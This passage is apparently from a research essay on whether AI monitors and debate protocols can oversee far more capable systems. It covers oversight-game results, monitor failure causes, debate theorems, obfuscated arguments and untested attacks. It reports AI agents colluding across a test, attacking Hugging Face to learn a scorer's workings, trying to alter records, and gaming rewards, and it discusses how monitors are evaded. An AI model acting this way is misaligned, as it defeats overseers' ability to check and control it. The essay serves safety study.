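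A flat line in the data is weaker evidence than any of these. In the three-part curve, a player's rating is flat at both the floor and the ceiling, and the two look the same over a short range. Suppose a monitor wins 64% of the time at every gap up to 300. If its opponents have reached their ceiling, it will keep winning 64% of the time at wider gaps. If they are still at their floor, and their rating rises by one point for each point of gap beyond 300, the monitor will win 50% of the time at a gap of 400 and 3% at a gap of 1,000.

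### Whether failures carry further than successes

Shah and colleagues use the working assumption that supervision gets harder as the gap widens. If so, a success rate measured at a small gap is an upper limit for wider ones. A result of 20% would mean that monitoring succeeds at most 20% of the time at any wider gap, but a result of 95% would rule out very little. For a given monitor and task, this limit requires only that monitoring never gets easier as the opponent improves.

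A more capable opponent that wants to avoid detection and makes good choices should do at least as well as a weaker one, because it can do everything the weaker one can, including copying its behaviour exactly. Engels and colleagues in effect assume this too. Some of their fitted slopes were slightly negative, which would mean that stronger opponents did worse. They considered these slopes noise around a flat slope and set them to zero before extending the lines.

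The argument is about an opponent's best possible play, but experiments measure what models do when told to play a role. The argument also assumes that all of the opponent's extra ability works against the overseer. Mafia and Backdoor Code fit this assumption, since stronger opponents did better in both, but Debate and Wargames are harder to interpret.

In Debate, stronger opponents did not make the judge's task noticeably harder. Another paper, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, 2024), reports that judges became more accurate when the debaters were stronger, although the gain was smaller than in earlier studies. A judge that failed with weak debaters might therefore do somewhat better with strong ones, which the assumption rules out.

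The slope in Debate is probably flat because one debater argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, so when both improve, the judge hears a better lie and a better rebuttal. A lone untrusted model has nobody of equal ability arguing against it, so the flat slope isn't good evidence that such a model would stop getting better at deception. It does show that an overseer may be able to use some of a strong model's ability against it, provided that the debaters compete. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

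The flat slope in Wargames may have more to do with the narrator than with the players. Gemini 2.0 Flash played the narrator in every game. An escape plan can succeed only if the narrator writes that it does, so a better plan helps only if the narrator can recognize that it is better. Engels and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that all the models came up with similar kinds of plans. They also caution that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. They made the game more realistic and told the narrator to be strict, but the opponents' slope hardly changed.

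Even taken at face value, a flat slope in Wargames wouldn't stop monitoring failures at small gaps from carrying over to large ones. If stronger opponents do exactly as well as weaker ones, a monitor will perform the same at a large gap as at a small one, so its successes at small gaps are as informative as its failures.

It is hard to tell whether the slope is zero or just small. With a slope of 1, the success rate of the monitor that started with a 200-point lead would drop from 76% to 40% over the 274 points that the team could test, and they could hardly have missed that. With a slope of 0.1, it would drop only to 73%, which would be easy to mistake for no change. But if a superintelligence were 5,000 points ahead of its monitor, that small slope would cut the success rate to 15%. Forecasts would therefore differ greatly depending on whether the Wargames results are described as mostly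 constant or slowly rising.

The inference from failure applies only to the monitor that failed. More capable overseers did better in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so one model's failure is a reason to try a stronger one and doesn't show that monitoring can't work at that gap. To conclude that monitoring itself fails, an experimenter would need to test the best monitor a developer could trust, with the best information and instructions available.

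When the monitor is already the best available, failures deserve more weight than successes. Engels and colleagues couldn't retrain many of their models because they were proprietary, so they relied on instructions, which they acknowledge may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. A monitor that loses to a model following instructions would probably do no better against one trained to evade it, but a monitor that wins might have scored well partly because its opponent was weak.

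## Monitors that understand too little to recognise harm

The fitted curves combine all missed harms, regardless of why the monitor missed them. Some causes of these misses should become more common as the monitored system becomes more capable, while others have little to do with how capable it is.

Suppose an AI agent writes a payment program for a shop, and the program sends customers' card numbers to an outside address. The line that does this is easy to read, but the monitor's instructions mention only whether payments go through, so it checks only that and approves the program. The monitor missed the problem because it didn't look for it, and better instructions would fix this without a better monitor.

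Suppose instead that the agent protects the card numbers with a type of encryption that specialists broke last year. The monitor examines the encryption but finds nothing wrong because it has no information about the break. It would have flagged the problem if someone had given it an article about the break.

Now suppose the agent designs a pricing system that thousands of shops adopt. Each rule is reasonable, but together the rules drive small suppliers out of business within three years. The monitor can read every rule and has every relevant fact, but neither it nor anyone else of its ability can work out how the rules will interact, so none of them can foresee the harm.

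A wider capability gap should have little effect on the monitor's failure to look, because it would have missed the card numbers no matter who wrote the program. Missing knowledge should become a bigger problem, since a more capable system knows more that its monitor doesn't. Overseers can partly make up for this by giving the monitor reference material or letting it read the agent's reasoning, as long as somebody they trust has the knowledge or the agent writes it down. Unforeseeable consequences should also become a bigger problem, and they are harder to remedy. With a superintelligence, there may be nobody trustworthy who could explain them to the monitor.

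Experimenters can plant harm with consequences that a small model can't work out, but only if they can work out those consequences themselves. Their results therefore include many cases where the monitor didn't look and some where it lacked knowledge, but almost none like the pricing system.

### Failures that one sentence can fix

Most published catch rates mix these causes. *The Oversight Gap*, the September 2026 paper whose theorem limits any monitor that reads a single record, partly separates them. Its author, Xin Xu, had nine language models monitor short exchanges from an imaginary AI service. In each, a customer asked for a piece of their own data, such as a delivery address, and the assistant replied with a value, which had sometimes leaked from another customer's records. The monitor had to approve or block the reply.

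Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they blocked and the share of clean replies they approved. A monitor that guesses, or that always gives the same answer, scores 50%.

In the hardest version, a coin flip decided which of two equally plausible values belonged to the customer, so nothing in the reply could reveal a leak. All nine models scored about 50%, the best any monitor could do. In the easiest version, the leaked value was the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak, but the nine models averaged 60.9%, with scores ranging from about 51% to 70%.

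More capable models did not do noticeably better. The rank correlation between capability and shortfall was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With nine models, Xu could have detected only a strong relation, so a moderate one may exist. The models ranged from a small Llama to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and none was near the frontier by the time the paper appeared.

Xu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the monitor to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested with and without this sentence, the average shortfall dropped from 41.1 points to 16.2 when it was included. In the hardest version it made no difference, as expected, because there was nothing to find. About 61% of the shortfall therefore occurred because the monitors did not check. Xu does not explain the remaining 16.2 points, and lack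 of ability may account for some of them.

The paper also has a formula for separating the causes:

1 − accuracy = (½ − ½D) + ½(D − D_H) + (½ + ½D_H − accuracy)

D measures how far clean and leaked replies differ statistically, from 0 if they don't differ to 1 if they never overlap. D_H is the largest difference that a given type of monitor could detect with the knowledge available to it. No monitor can avoid an error of ½ − ½D. Missing knowledge adds ½(D − D_H), and the final term is the error from evidence that the monitor could have used but didn't.

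To isolate the effect of missing knowledge, Xu ran a version in which every leaked value was one the experimenter had picked in advance from the right kind of values. Anyone who knew the picks could have scored 100%, but the models didn't know them, and reading the replies more closely would not have helped.

| Leaked value | Best possible score | 20-line program | Average of the models | Main cause of errors |
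|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by coin flip | 50% | 50% | about 50% | no evidence in the reply |
| Picked in advance by the experimenter | 100% | 50% | 49.8% | missing knowledge |
| Wrong kind of value | 100% | 100% | 60.9% | failure to look |

Anything a monitor can't work out lowers D_H just as a missing fact does, so unforeseeable consequences would also appear in the middle term. That term might be very large for a superintelligence, and none of Xu's tests was meant to estimate it.

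Monitors missed obvious leaks in this test, but the 60.9% is weak evidence that they would fail against a cleverer opponent. The test had no clever opponent, and one sentence of instruction removed most of the problem. A monitor's failures are evidence about wider capability gaps only if it had good instructions, and Xu's result suggests that poor instructions can lower its score by 25 points.

The improvement also depended on knowing what to check. Xu had planted the leaks and so could write the perfect hint. People overseeing a superintelligence could write hints only for harms they had thought of, so a monitor's score after such a hint is weak evidence of whether it would catch other harms.

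Instructions that work for one harm may not work for another. In a further test, Xu showed the monitors a second run of the same request, with another customer's data changed, and told them to block the reply if the two values differed. Average accuracy rose to 90%, but it stayed at chance when the models had to imagine the second run instead of seeing it. Xu then used the same method to detect flattery, where an assistant's verdict follows the opinion of the person asking. Average accuracy was 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and one that had scored in the high nineties on leaks was at chance on flattery.

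More capable models can also miss problems because they don't look for them. For an early draft of the benchmark, Xu asked two frontier models to check the exchanges for accidental clues, and both approved all 40 types of data. A simple count later showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Correcting this invalidated three of the paper's original findings.

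It can be hard to tell from results alone whether a monitor lacked ability. In a small, informal test posted on an online forum in August 2026, seven monitors reviewed a coding agent's work, and all seven, large and small, missed all four planted backdoors. Another model then caught three of the four, although its 27 billion parameters made it smaller than several of the monitors that had failed. Four backdoors are too few to establish a rate, but the test shows how easily people could wrongly conclude that no monitor of this generation can catch a harm because every monitor tested so far has missed it.

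### Why a weak checker can sometimes be enough

The best argument that monitoring could survive a very large capability gap is that checking work often takes far less ability than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a minute with a pencil. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time, yet a laptop can check a proposed answer instantly. A superintelligence could not make the laptop accept a wrong answer unless it interfered with the laptop.

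Factors are easy to check because multiplying them together shows whether they are correct. Some true claims have no similarly short evidence, but a weak checker can still test some of these by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with modest abilities questions a prover that may have unlimited abilities and may be lying.

A textbook example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the dots of one makes its lines match the other's. A prover can show that two graphs have the same structure by giving the renaming. But suppose the prover claims that they differ. With 20 dots there are about 2.4 billion billion possible renamings, and the verifier can't try them all. Instead, the verifier can do the following:

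1. Flip a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Rename its dots at random and send the result to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which graph it came from.

If the graphs differ in structure, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a prover with unlimited ability can always tell which. If they have the same structure, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so a lying prover guesses the coin flip correctly half the time, however intelligent it is.

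With fresh coins each round, a liar passes all 20 rounds with probability (½)²⁰, or about one in a million, and passes 30 with probability of about one in a billion. The verifier doesn't need to be able to compare the graphs. The protocol therefore gives a kind of lower bound on the catch rate that experiments can't establish. The theorem in *The Oversight Gap* also helps the overseer here, because the prover, rather than the overseer, has to distinguish two identical distributions.

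The proof relies on the coin staying secret, the shuffling being random and the verifier carrying out each step correctly. A prover that could read the verifier's memory would pass every round. The claim that two graphs differ also has an exact definition, whereas deciding whether a pricing system is harmless requires judgement.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tries to apply the idea to discussions between a person and a language model. Its protocol accepts a claim only after it passes several checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most 20% for each check, regardless of the results of the others, a false claim passes five checks at most about one time in 3,000. It is hard to find checks on ordinary claims that stay within the 20% limit when the other party is far more capable than the person checking.

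### What debate adds, and what its theorems assume

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed replacing the verifier's mathematical tricks with a second capable system. The format is the same as in Engels and colleagues' Debate game, except that the weaker judge is usually a person.

Suppose the proposer supports a claim with ten smaller claims, and each of those with ten more, down through six levels. The full argument ends in a million small claims, too many for a person to read. But if the main claim is false, at least one of the ten below it must be false. The challenger picks a false one, the proposer breaks it down, and the challenger picks again. After six choices the judge has a single small claim to check, and the challenger wins if it is false.

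According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and his colleagues proved that debate with optimal play lets a polynomial-time judge answer any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve when its memory is limited in the same way, however long that takes. So in principle the judge can settle questions far beyond what it could work out alone.

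Each part of the theorem rests on an assumption. Optimal play requires a challenger that can always find a false claim among the ten, which may take practically unlimited computing power. The judge must answer the last small question correctly every time. The question being debated must have a right answer that the small claims determine. The two debaters must compete, because a challenger that wanted the proposer to win could choose a true claim.

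Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras later relaxed the requirement of unlimited computing power in a scheme called doubly-efficient debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which the proposer reports the steps of a computation that may include calls to human judgement. A cross-examiner can dispute any step, and the verifier then rules on that step alone. Both debaters need only polynomial time, and the verifier consults human judgement far less often than it would if it ran the computation itself.

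The scheme works for a narrower class of problems than the original, because somebody must be able to write the task as a procedure that the honest debater can carry out. It suits work such as screening 100,000 documents against fixed criteria, where a person could do each step but not all of them. The scheme wouldn't work for designing the pricing system, because people don't have a procedure that would reveal its effects.

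*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of a debate a judge must read to decide correctly. It argues that even complex tasks may need very few human judgements. Human time would then not be the limiting factor, provided those few judgements were right.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The most important objection is the obfuscated arguments problem, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent can't find the false one, even when the opponent knows there must be one.

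If a dishonest proposer makes an argument with 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and an equally capable challenger can't tell which any better than the proposer can, the challenger has to pick a step at random. The challenger then finds the error in an average of one debate in 1,000, and the proposer wins the rest. The judge can't reject every argument in which the challenger finds no flaw, because that would also reject sound arguments. Making both debaters more capable doesn't necessarily help, because the proposer can then construct harder steps.

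*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the challenger's job from finding the flaw to estimating the probability that each subclaim is true. The proposer must then choose a subclaim and argue that its estimate is too high or too low. In the example, the challenger could give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. A proposer who also doesn't know where the flaw is will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

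This works well only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that it doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The 1,000-step argument is very unstable. If each step had a probability of 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the argument would have a 90% chance of being sound, and few judges could tell 99.99% from 99.9%. The paper shows that instability makes the method less useful rather than unsafe. An honest estimator can still defeat false arguments, but the method may be unable to establish true ones.

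Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a simpler method for the same class of problems. Their example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 can really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. A challenger who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a misreported paper, even without knowing which ones they are.

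If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper could reverse the result, and the challenger's chance of finding it falls to one in 50. Li and colleagues therefore add a rule that the proposer automatically loses if the challenger shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. They measure sensitivity with a number, ρ, such that a random check with the right weights has at least a one in ρ chance of catching a lie. In the example with 66 papers, ρ is about 4.

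If an argument has d levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is one in 1,024, so about 3,000 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Checking every branch would mean examining 99⁵ small claims, or about 9.5 billion. The guarantee holds for each individual question and against every strategy the proposer might use. The challenger only needs to understand how the argument fits together.

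Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Classical interactive proofs get some of their power from using the exact rules of the computation. Li and colleagues consider this implausible for human judgement, because a designer would almost need to be able to read the code that implements it.

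This limit matters for monitoring because a monitor that approves an agent's work has to accept a claim such as "none of these 10,000 lines is harmful", which is false if a single line is harmful. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a claim that requires 10,000 statements to be true has a ρ of 10,000, the highest possible for that many statements. Random checks then take almost as much work as reading everything. The claims a monitor most needs to settle are therefore among the worst suited to this method, unless the challenger can find the harmful line.

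### How weak judges have done in practice

Early experiments gave the debaters a passage of text that the judge couldn't see. In that setting, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Earlier tests of short debates had shown no benefit. Zachary Kenton's 2024 study, which also included tasks without hidden text, found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

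The difference suggests that debate mostly supplied missing knowledge. If a judge can't see a passage, a debater can quote the relevant line, and the judge will understand it. A monitor watching a superintelligence might see every line and still not understand what the lines do.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a situation closer to that one, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was right. In some runs it also read comments from a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that was free to agree or disagree. The paper compared this with consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its answer without a critic.

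| Stronger model / judge | Problems solved alone, stronger model | Problems solved alone, judge | Change in judge's score from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
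| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The judge's score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The gap in solving ability doesn't predict which pairings benefit. Gains were large at both the largest gap (50 points) and the smallest (less than 9 points).

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony to summarise. Those judges checked less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a well-supported hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

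These results are encouraging because a judge that could solve only one puzzle in eight still benefited from a critic. The critic helped mainly by leading the judge to reject wrong answers, and a single critique was as useful as a full exchange. But nobody had instructed or trained the critic to mislead the judge. If the critic were an untrusted superintelligence, the judge would have to determine whether its objections were honest and whether it was withholding others.

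Another test is whether debate holds up when training rewards a model for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, trained alongside the model to argue that the solution was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer.

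Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the training used an answer key instead of a judge. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and having an answer key. Debate training also overrode a mild form of bad intent, an instruction from the researchers to give wrong answers, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win.

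The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it soon won almost every game, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something limits them. When they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it learned only slowly, but a critic trained simply to classify solutions became accurate. Knowing that a solution is wrong and getting a weaker judge to see why are evidently different skills. Kenton and colleagues also caution that the gap between a person and a superhuman system may cause different kinds of failure from the gap between two Gemini models.

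People may be better judges than small models in some respects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, then chose between a true and a false statement. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy started low partly because the experimenters arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false general belief. It did not improve when a single model argued one side.

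AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The human result is more relevant to superintelligence because the judges may be people, and their 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing between two statements. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy to 65.3%. Neither figure tests the theorems directly, because participants had to decide the whole question after three short turns from each side, rather than judging one small claim at the end of a long series.

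People also have weaknesses that a debater can exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), about 62% of judges sided with a debater whose arguments drew on a known bias in human reasoning. Noticing the bias did not seem to protect them. Of the 13 judges whose comments alluded to it, eight still chose that debater, about the same proportion as among judges who mentioned no flaw. Judges who looked for inconsistencies were misled less often, though there were only eight of them.

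Other researchers have asked a weak model for comments instead of a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, read a weaker model's critique and then revise its answer. On competition mathematics, the strong model's score rose from 71.7% on the first attempt to 75% after the critiques, although the weak model itself scored only 40%. On a test of following instructions, the strong model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

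A critic can evidently give useful feedback on work it couldn't have done itself. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt, because the strong model working alone did not get to revise. On the instruction test with 16 attempts per problem, even the critiques that the researchers had selected as the most harmful left the score about 10 points higher than it was without critiques. On science questions, the most harmful critiques eliminated the gain.

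The more important limitation is that the strong model was, in effect, working towards the right answer. It could use good comments and ignore bad ones, whereas an untrusted model might ignore comments because they were good. Jin and colleagues also kept critiques for training only if they led to answers already known to be correct. Nobody could filter critiques that way for a question only a superintelligence can answer.

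### Which harms the proofs could cover

Some harms amount to breaking an exact rule, such as that a program must never gain administrator privileges or that a bridge design must carry a stated load. If people can write the rule down and a machine can verify a proof that the work obeys it, the intelligence of whoever produced the work matters only if it lets them tamper with the machine. But the proof guarantees only that the work obeys that rule. The shop's payment program could obey a rule about administrator privileges and still send card numbers abroad.

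The method of Li and colleagues suits claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. A superintelligence might report that a drug is safe because most of 200 independent trials found no serious side effects. If it misreported enough trials to reverse that conclusion, checking a few trials at random will probably reveal the misreporting. The checks work only if a person can tell whether an individual trial was sound and the trials don't all share an error that nobody can see.

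A single harmful act hidden among thousands of harmless ones is a harder case. If a second superintelligence can find the act and is willing to point it out, the judge may need to understand only one line of code, and debate could work even when the judge is far less capable than the systems debating. If hiding the line is much easier than finding it, the second system is in the same position as the challenger with 1,000 steps to choose from. Theory doesn't determine which is easier. The trend in Engels and colleagues' code game favoured the saboteurs, but most of the sabotage was simple.

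The pricing system fits none of these patterns well. A debate about it would eventually reach a small question, such as whether suppliers in one region will accept lower prices next year. The theorems assume that the judge answers that question correctly, but answering it requires a forecast, and the debaters may understand the market far better than the judge. A trial in one town could replace some forecasts with observations, but it would not reveal effects that appear only when thousands of shops use the system.

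People may also disagree about whether an outcome is harmful. Some would welcome lower prices even if small suppliers closed, and a debate can't lead a judge to the right answer if there isn't one. A developer could therefore get strong guarantees when a superintelligence does work such as mathematical proofs, but not when it gives advice on how to run an economy.

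## Attacks that no tested model could have devised

Where nobody can prove that a monitor will work, a developer has to rely on tests, and a test contains only the attacks that its models and designers came up with. A superintelligence might come up with others. This argument from novelty applies however well a monitor has scored:

1. A test samples the strategies that present models and testers can produce.
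2. A far more capable system could use strategies outside that set.
3. A catch rate measured on the tested strategies therefore sets no lower limit on the catch rate for the others.

Every test samples in this way, and the conclusion follows by arithmetic. The dispute is over whether a superintelligence would have untested strategies that a monitor would miss.

### How much a perfect score rules out

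Suppose a monitor catches all 300 attacks in a test. If attacks succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of all 300 failing would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), and at any higher success rate it would be even smaller. The experimenter can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after n attempts without a success the upper limit is about 3/n. For 3,000 attempts, the limit would be about 0.1%.

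Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing evidence of harm from treatments, warns that a count of zero doesn't show that a drug is harmless. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, researchers can also apply the rule to subgroups. If 60 of 300 patients were over 70 and none of the 60 was harmed, the limit for people over 70 is about 5%. If the trial included no children, it sets no limit for children, however many adults took part. Likewise, experiments with weaker models set no limit for attacks that only a superintelligence could devise.

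The rule also assumes independent attempts. Suppose the 300 attacks were ten ideas tried 30 times each, and each idea either always works against this monitor or never does. The experimenter has in effect made ten attempts, and the upper limit is about 26% instead of 1%. A model that has to produce 300 attacks may well keep returning to a few ideas, so a test can cover much less than the number of attempts suggests.

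Let w be the share of future attacks that are of a kind the monitor never catches, and let m be the share of all other attacks that it misses. Then:

overall failure rate = w + (1 − w) × m

The failure rate is at least w, whatever the test found, because the test provides information only about m.

| Share of attacks never caught (w) | Upper limit on failure after 300 perfect tests | Upper limit on failure after 3,000 perfect tests |
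|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

If w is 10%, running ten times as many tests hardly changes the result.

Unlike the share of children in a population, w depends on which attacks the opponent chooses. An opponent that knows which attacks the monitor misses will use only those, so w will be 100%. One that can't tell will waste some attempts on attacks the monitor can catch.

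The formula doesn't show that w is above zero. If a test already included the best possible strategy, as a test of counting-to-21 could, a more intelligent model couldn't find a better one. A new strategy may also be easy to detect. If half of future attacks are new and the monitor catches 80% of those, the new attacks add only 10 percentage points to the failure rate. An argument from novelty therefore needs reasons to think that new strategies exist and that the monitor would miss them.

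### Whether stronger models deceived differently

If greater capability brings new ways to deceive, signs of this might appear among existing models. Engels and colleagues looked for them in two of their oversight games.

In the code game, a model had to think of five ideas for sabotage, choose the most promising and carry it out. It could start again up to four times if the result didn't work. Stronger models produced working sabotage more often, but they were no better at deceiving overseers with it.

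This finding is about averages, and some attacks did far better. Only three of the overseers identified one particular piece of sabotage by ChatGPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. An opponent that could recognise its best ideas and use only those would beat its own average. The comparison may also cover different programs for different models, since stronger models presumably sabotaged some programs that weaker ones couldn't. Those programs might have been easier or harder to hide sabotage in.

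For Wargames, the role-play about an escaping AI, the team had Gemini 2.5 pick out strategies from 100 randomly chosen game summaries. They grouped these by hand into eight categories, and the narrator model scored how much each escaping AI used each one. The mix of strategies was roughly similar across models.

This method could easily miss a new strategy. A strategy that appeared in one game in 200 would be missing from a random sample of 100 games about 61% of the time, and an unusual plan that did appear might be put in a broader category. The narrator may also have made the games more alike than the players' plans were. It repeatedly used the same fictional scientist, who seems to come from a chat website, as the person the AI was trying to manipulate, and she appeared in 12% of the transcripts.

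These results could mean that greater capability does little to help a model deceive. There may be only so many ways to hide a change in a short program, and even the weaker models may know most of them. The results could also mean that no tested model had reached the level at which capability starts to help, in which case they would tell us little about how a superintelligence would hide a change.

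The results don't show which reading is right, but other evidence counts against the first reading as a general rule. Most of the sabotage in the code game was simple, whereas human experts have attacked real software in much more complex ways, so better strategies than those in the test already exist. At some point between the tested models' level of capability and that of those experts, greater capability does make deception more effective. Nobody knows how much more effective deception would become beyond human level, and the improvement might be small for short programs and large for complicated systems.

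### A group attack that no designer had planned for

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had its own task and was meant to work without contact with the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

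Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another came from that group. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, and they were trying to get around that check. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

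The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a lot of time. Testing the agents one at a time and adding up their abilities would not have revealed this.

Even people who knew that an attack had happened misjudged what it involved. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, lists five things she got wrong at the start. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to steal answers. She didn't expect there to be so many agents, or that they would communicate so much, be willing to help one another, and try to alter records of what they had done. Designers of monitoring tests rely on the same kind of guesswork when they decide which attacks to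 include.

But models of the time were capable of the agents' behaviour, since they produced it. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released publicly. The behaviour had also appeared before the attack. OpenAI traced the first unauthorised message to 12 May, and one of its teams noticed some of the activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool also raised an alert on 27 June. The attack was therefore a surprise partly because people had not acted on the warnings.

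The incident is good evidence that designers' lists of possible attacks are incomplete, even for current models. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the agents did not defeat a monitor that was watching for such behaviour. OpenAI had not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, and the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI used the incident to improve how they detect this kind of behaviour.

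Cotra draws a more worrying conclusion from the speed of the change. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case involved a single agent that cheated on its own task. She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to try hard to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company, and she expects them to be able to do so within six months. This is a personal forecast based largely on two points in time. She also assumes that future agents will want to deceive people, whereas the agents in July were mostly trying to deceive a scorer. But she is right that similar methods could have served either purpose.

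### Giving the attacker extra help

Testers can try to prepare for future systems by giving today's attackers more time, information about the monitor or ideas from human experts. OpenAI did some of this in July, when it ran the agents without its usual safeguards and let some of them reason for far longer than its customers' versions can. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised exchange when they could reason for longer. Extra help can therefore bring out behaviour that would otherwise be rare, and a monitor that works against a well-equipped attacker deserves more trust than one tested only against ordinary models.

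But testers can help only in ways they think of. OpenAI gave its agents more time to reason because it wanted to measure their highest skill, and a large group of them worked together. A test of each agent's individual skill might have recorded that as a few extra solved tasks, or not recorded it.

If human experts suggest attacks, the test is still limited to what the best people and models can devise together. This may be well beyond what the next model could find alone, so the test is useful evidence about systems near human ability. But a superintelligence would by definition be better than those experts, so it might devise attacks that the test missed.

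Testers can avoid this limit by assuming that a superintelligence will always find an attack the monitor misses, which sets w at 100%. Safety would then have to come from restricting what the system can do, or from a guarantee that holds against any opponent. This is a cautious way to plan, but it accepts the novelty argument, because it gives the monitor's test results no weight.

A developer could assume instead that the monitor will miss every new kind of attack but still catch familiar kinds at the tested rate. The monitor would then at least force an opponent to find something new. If the opponent had to experiment, the monitor could catch it trying attacks that turned out to be of a familiar kind. With an 80% catch rate, the monitor would miss three such attempts in a row less than 1% of the time, provided its misses were independent. A superintelligence might not need to experiment,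 though, if it could predict what the monitor would flag.

### New methods with familiar effects

A plan, however original, can cause harm only through actions, such as sending a message, changing a file or making a payment. A monitor can look for harmful actions without knowing the plan behind them. A bank that phones its customers before every large transfer can stop many thefts without knowing how the thieves got the passwords.

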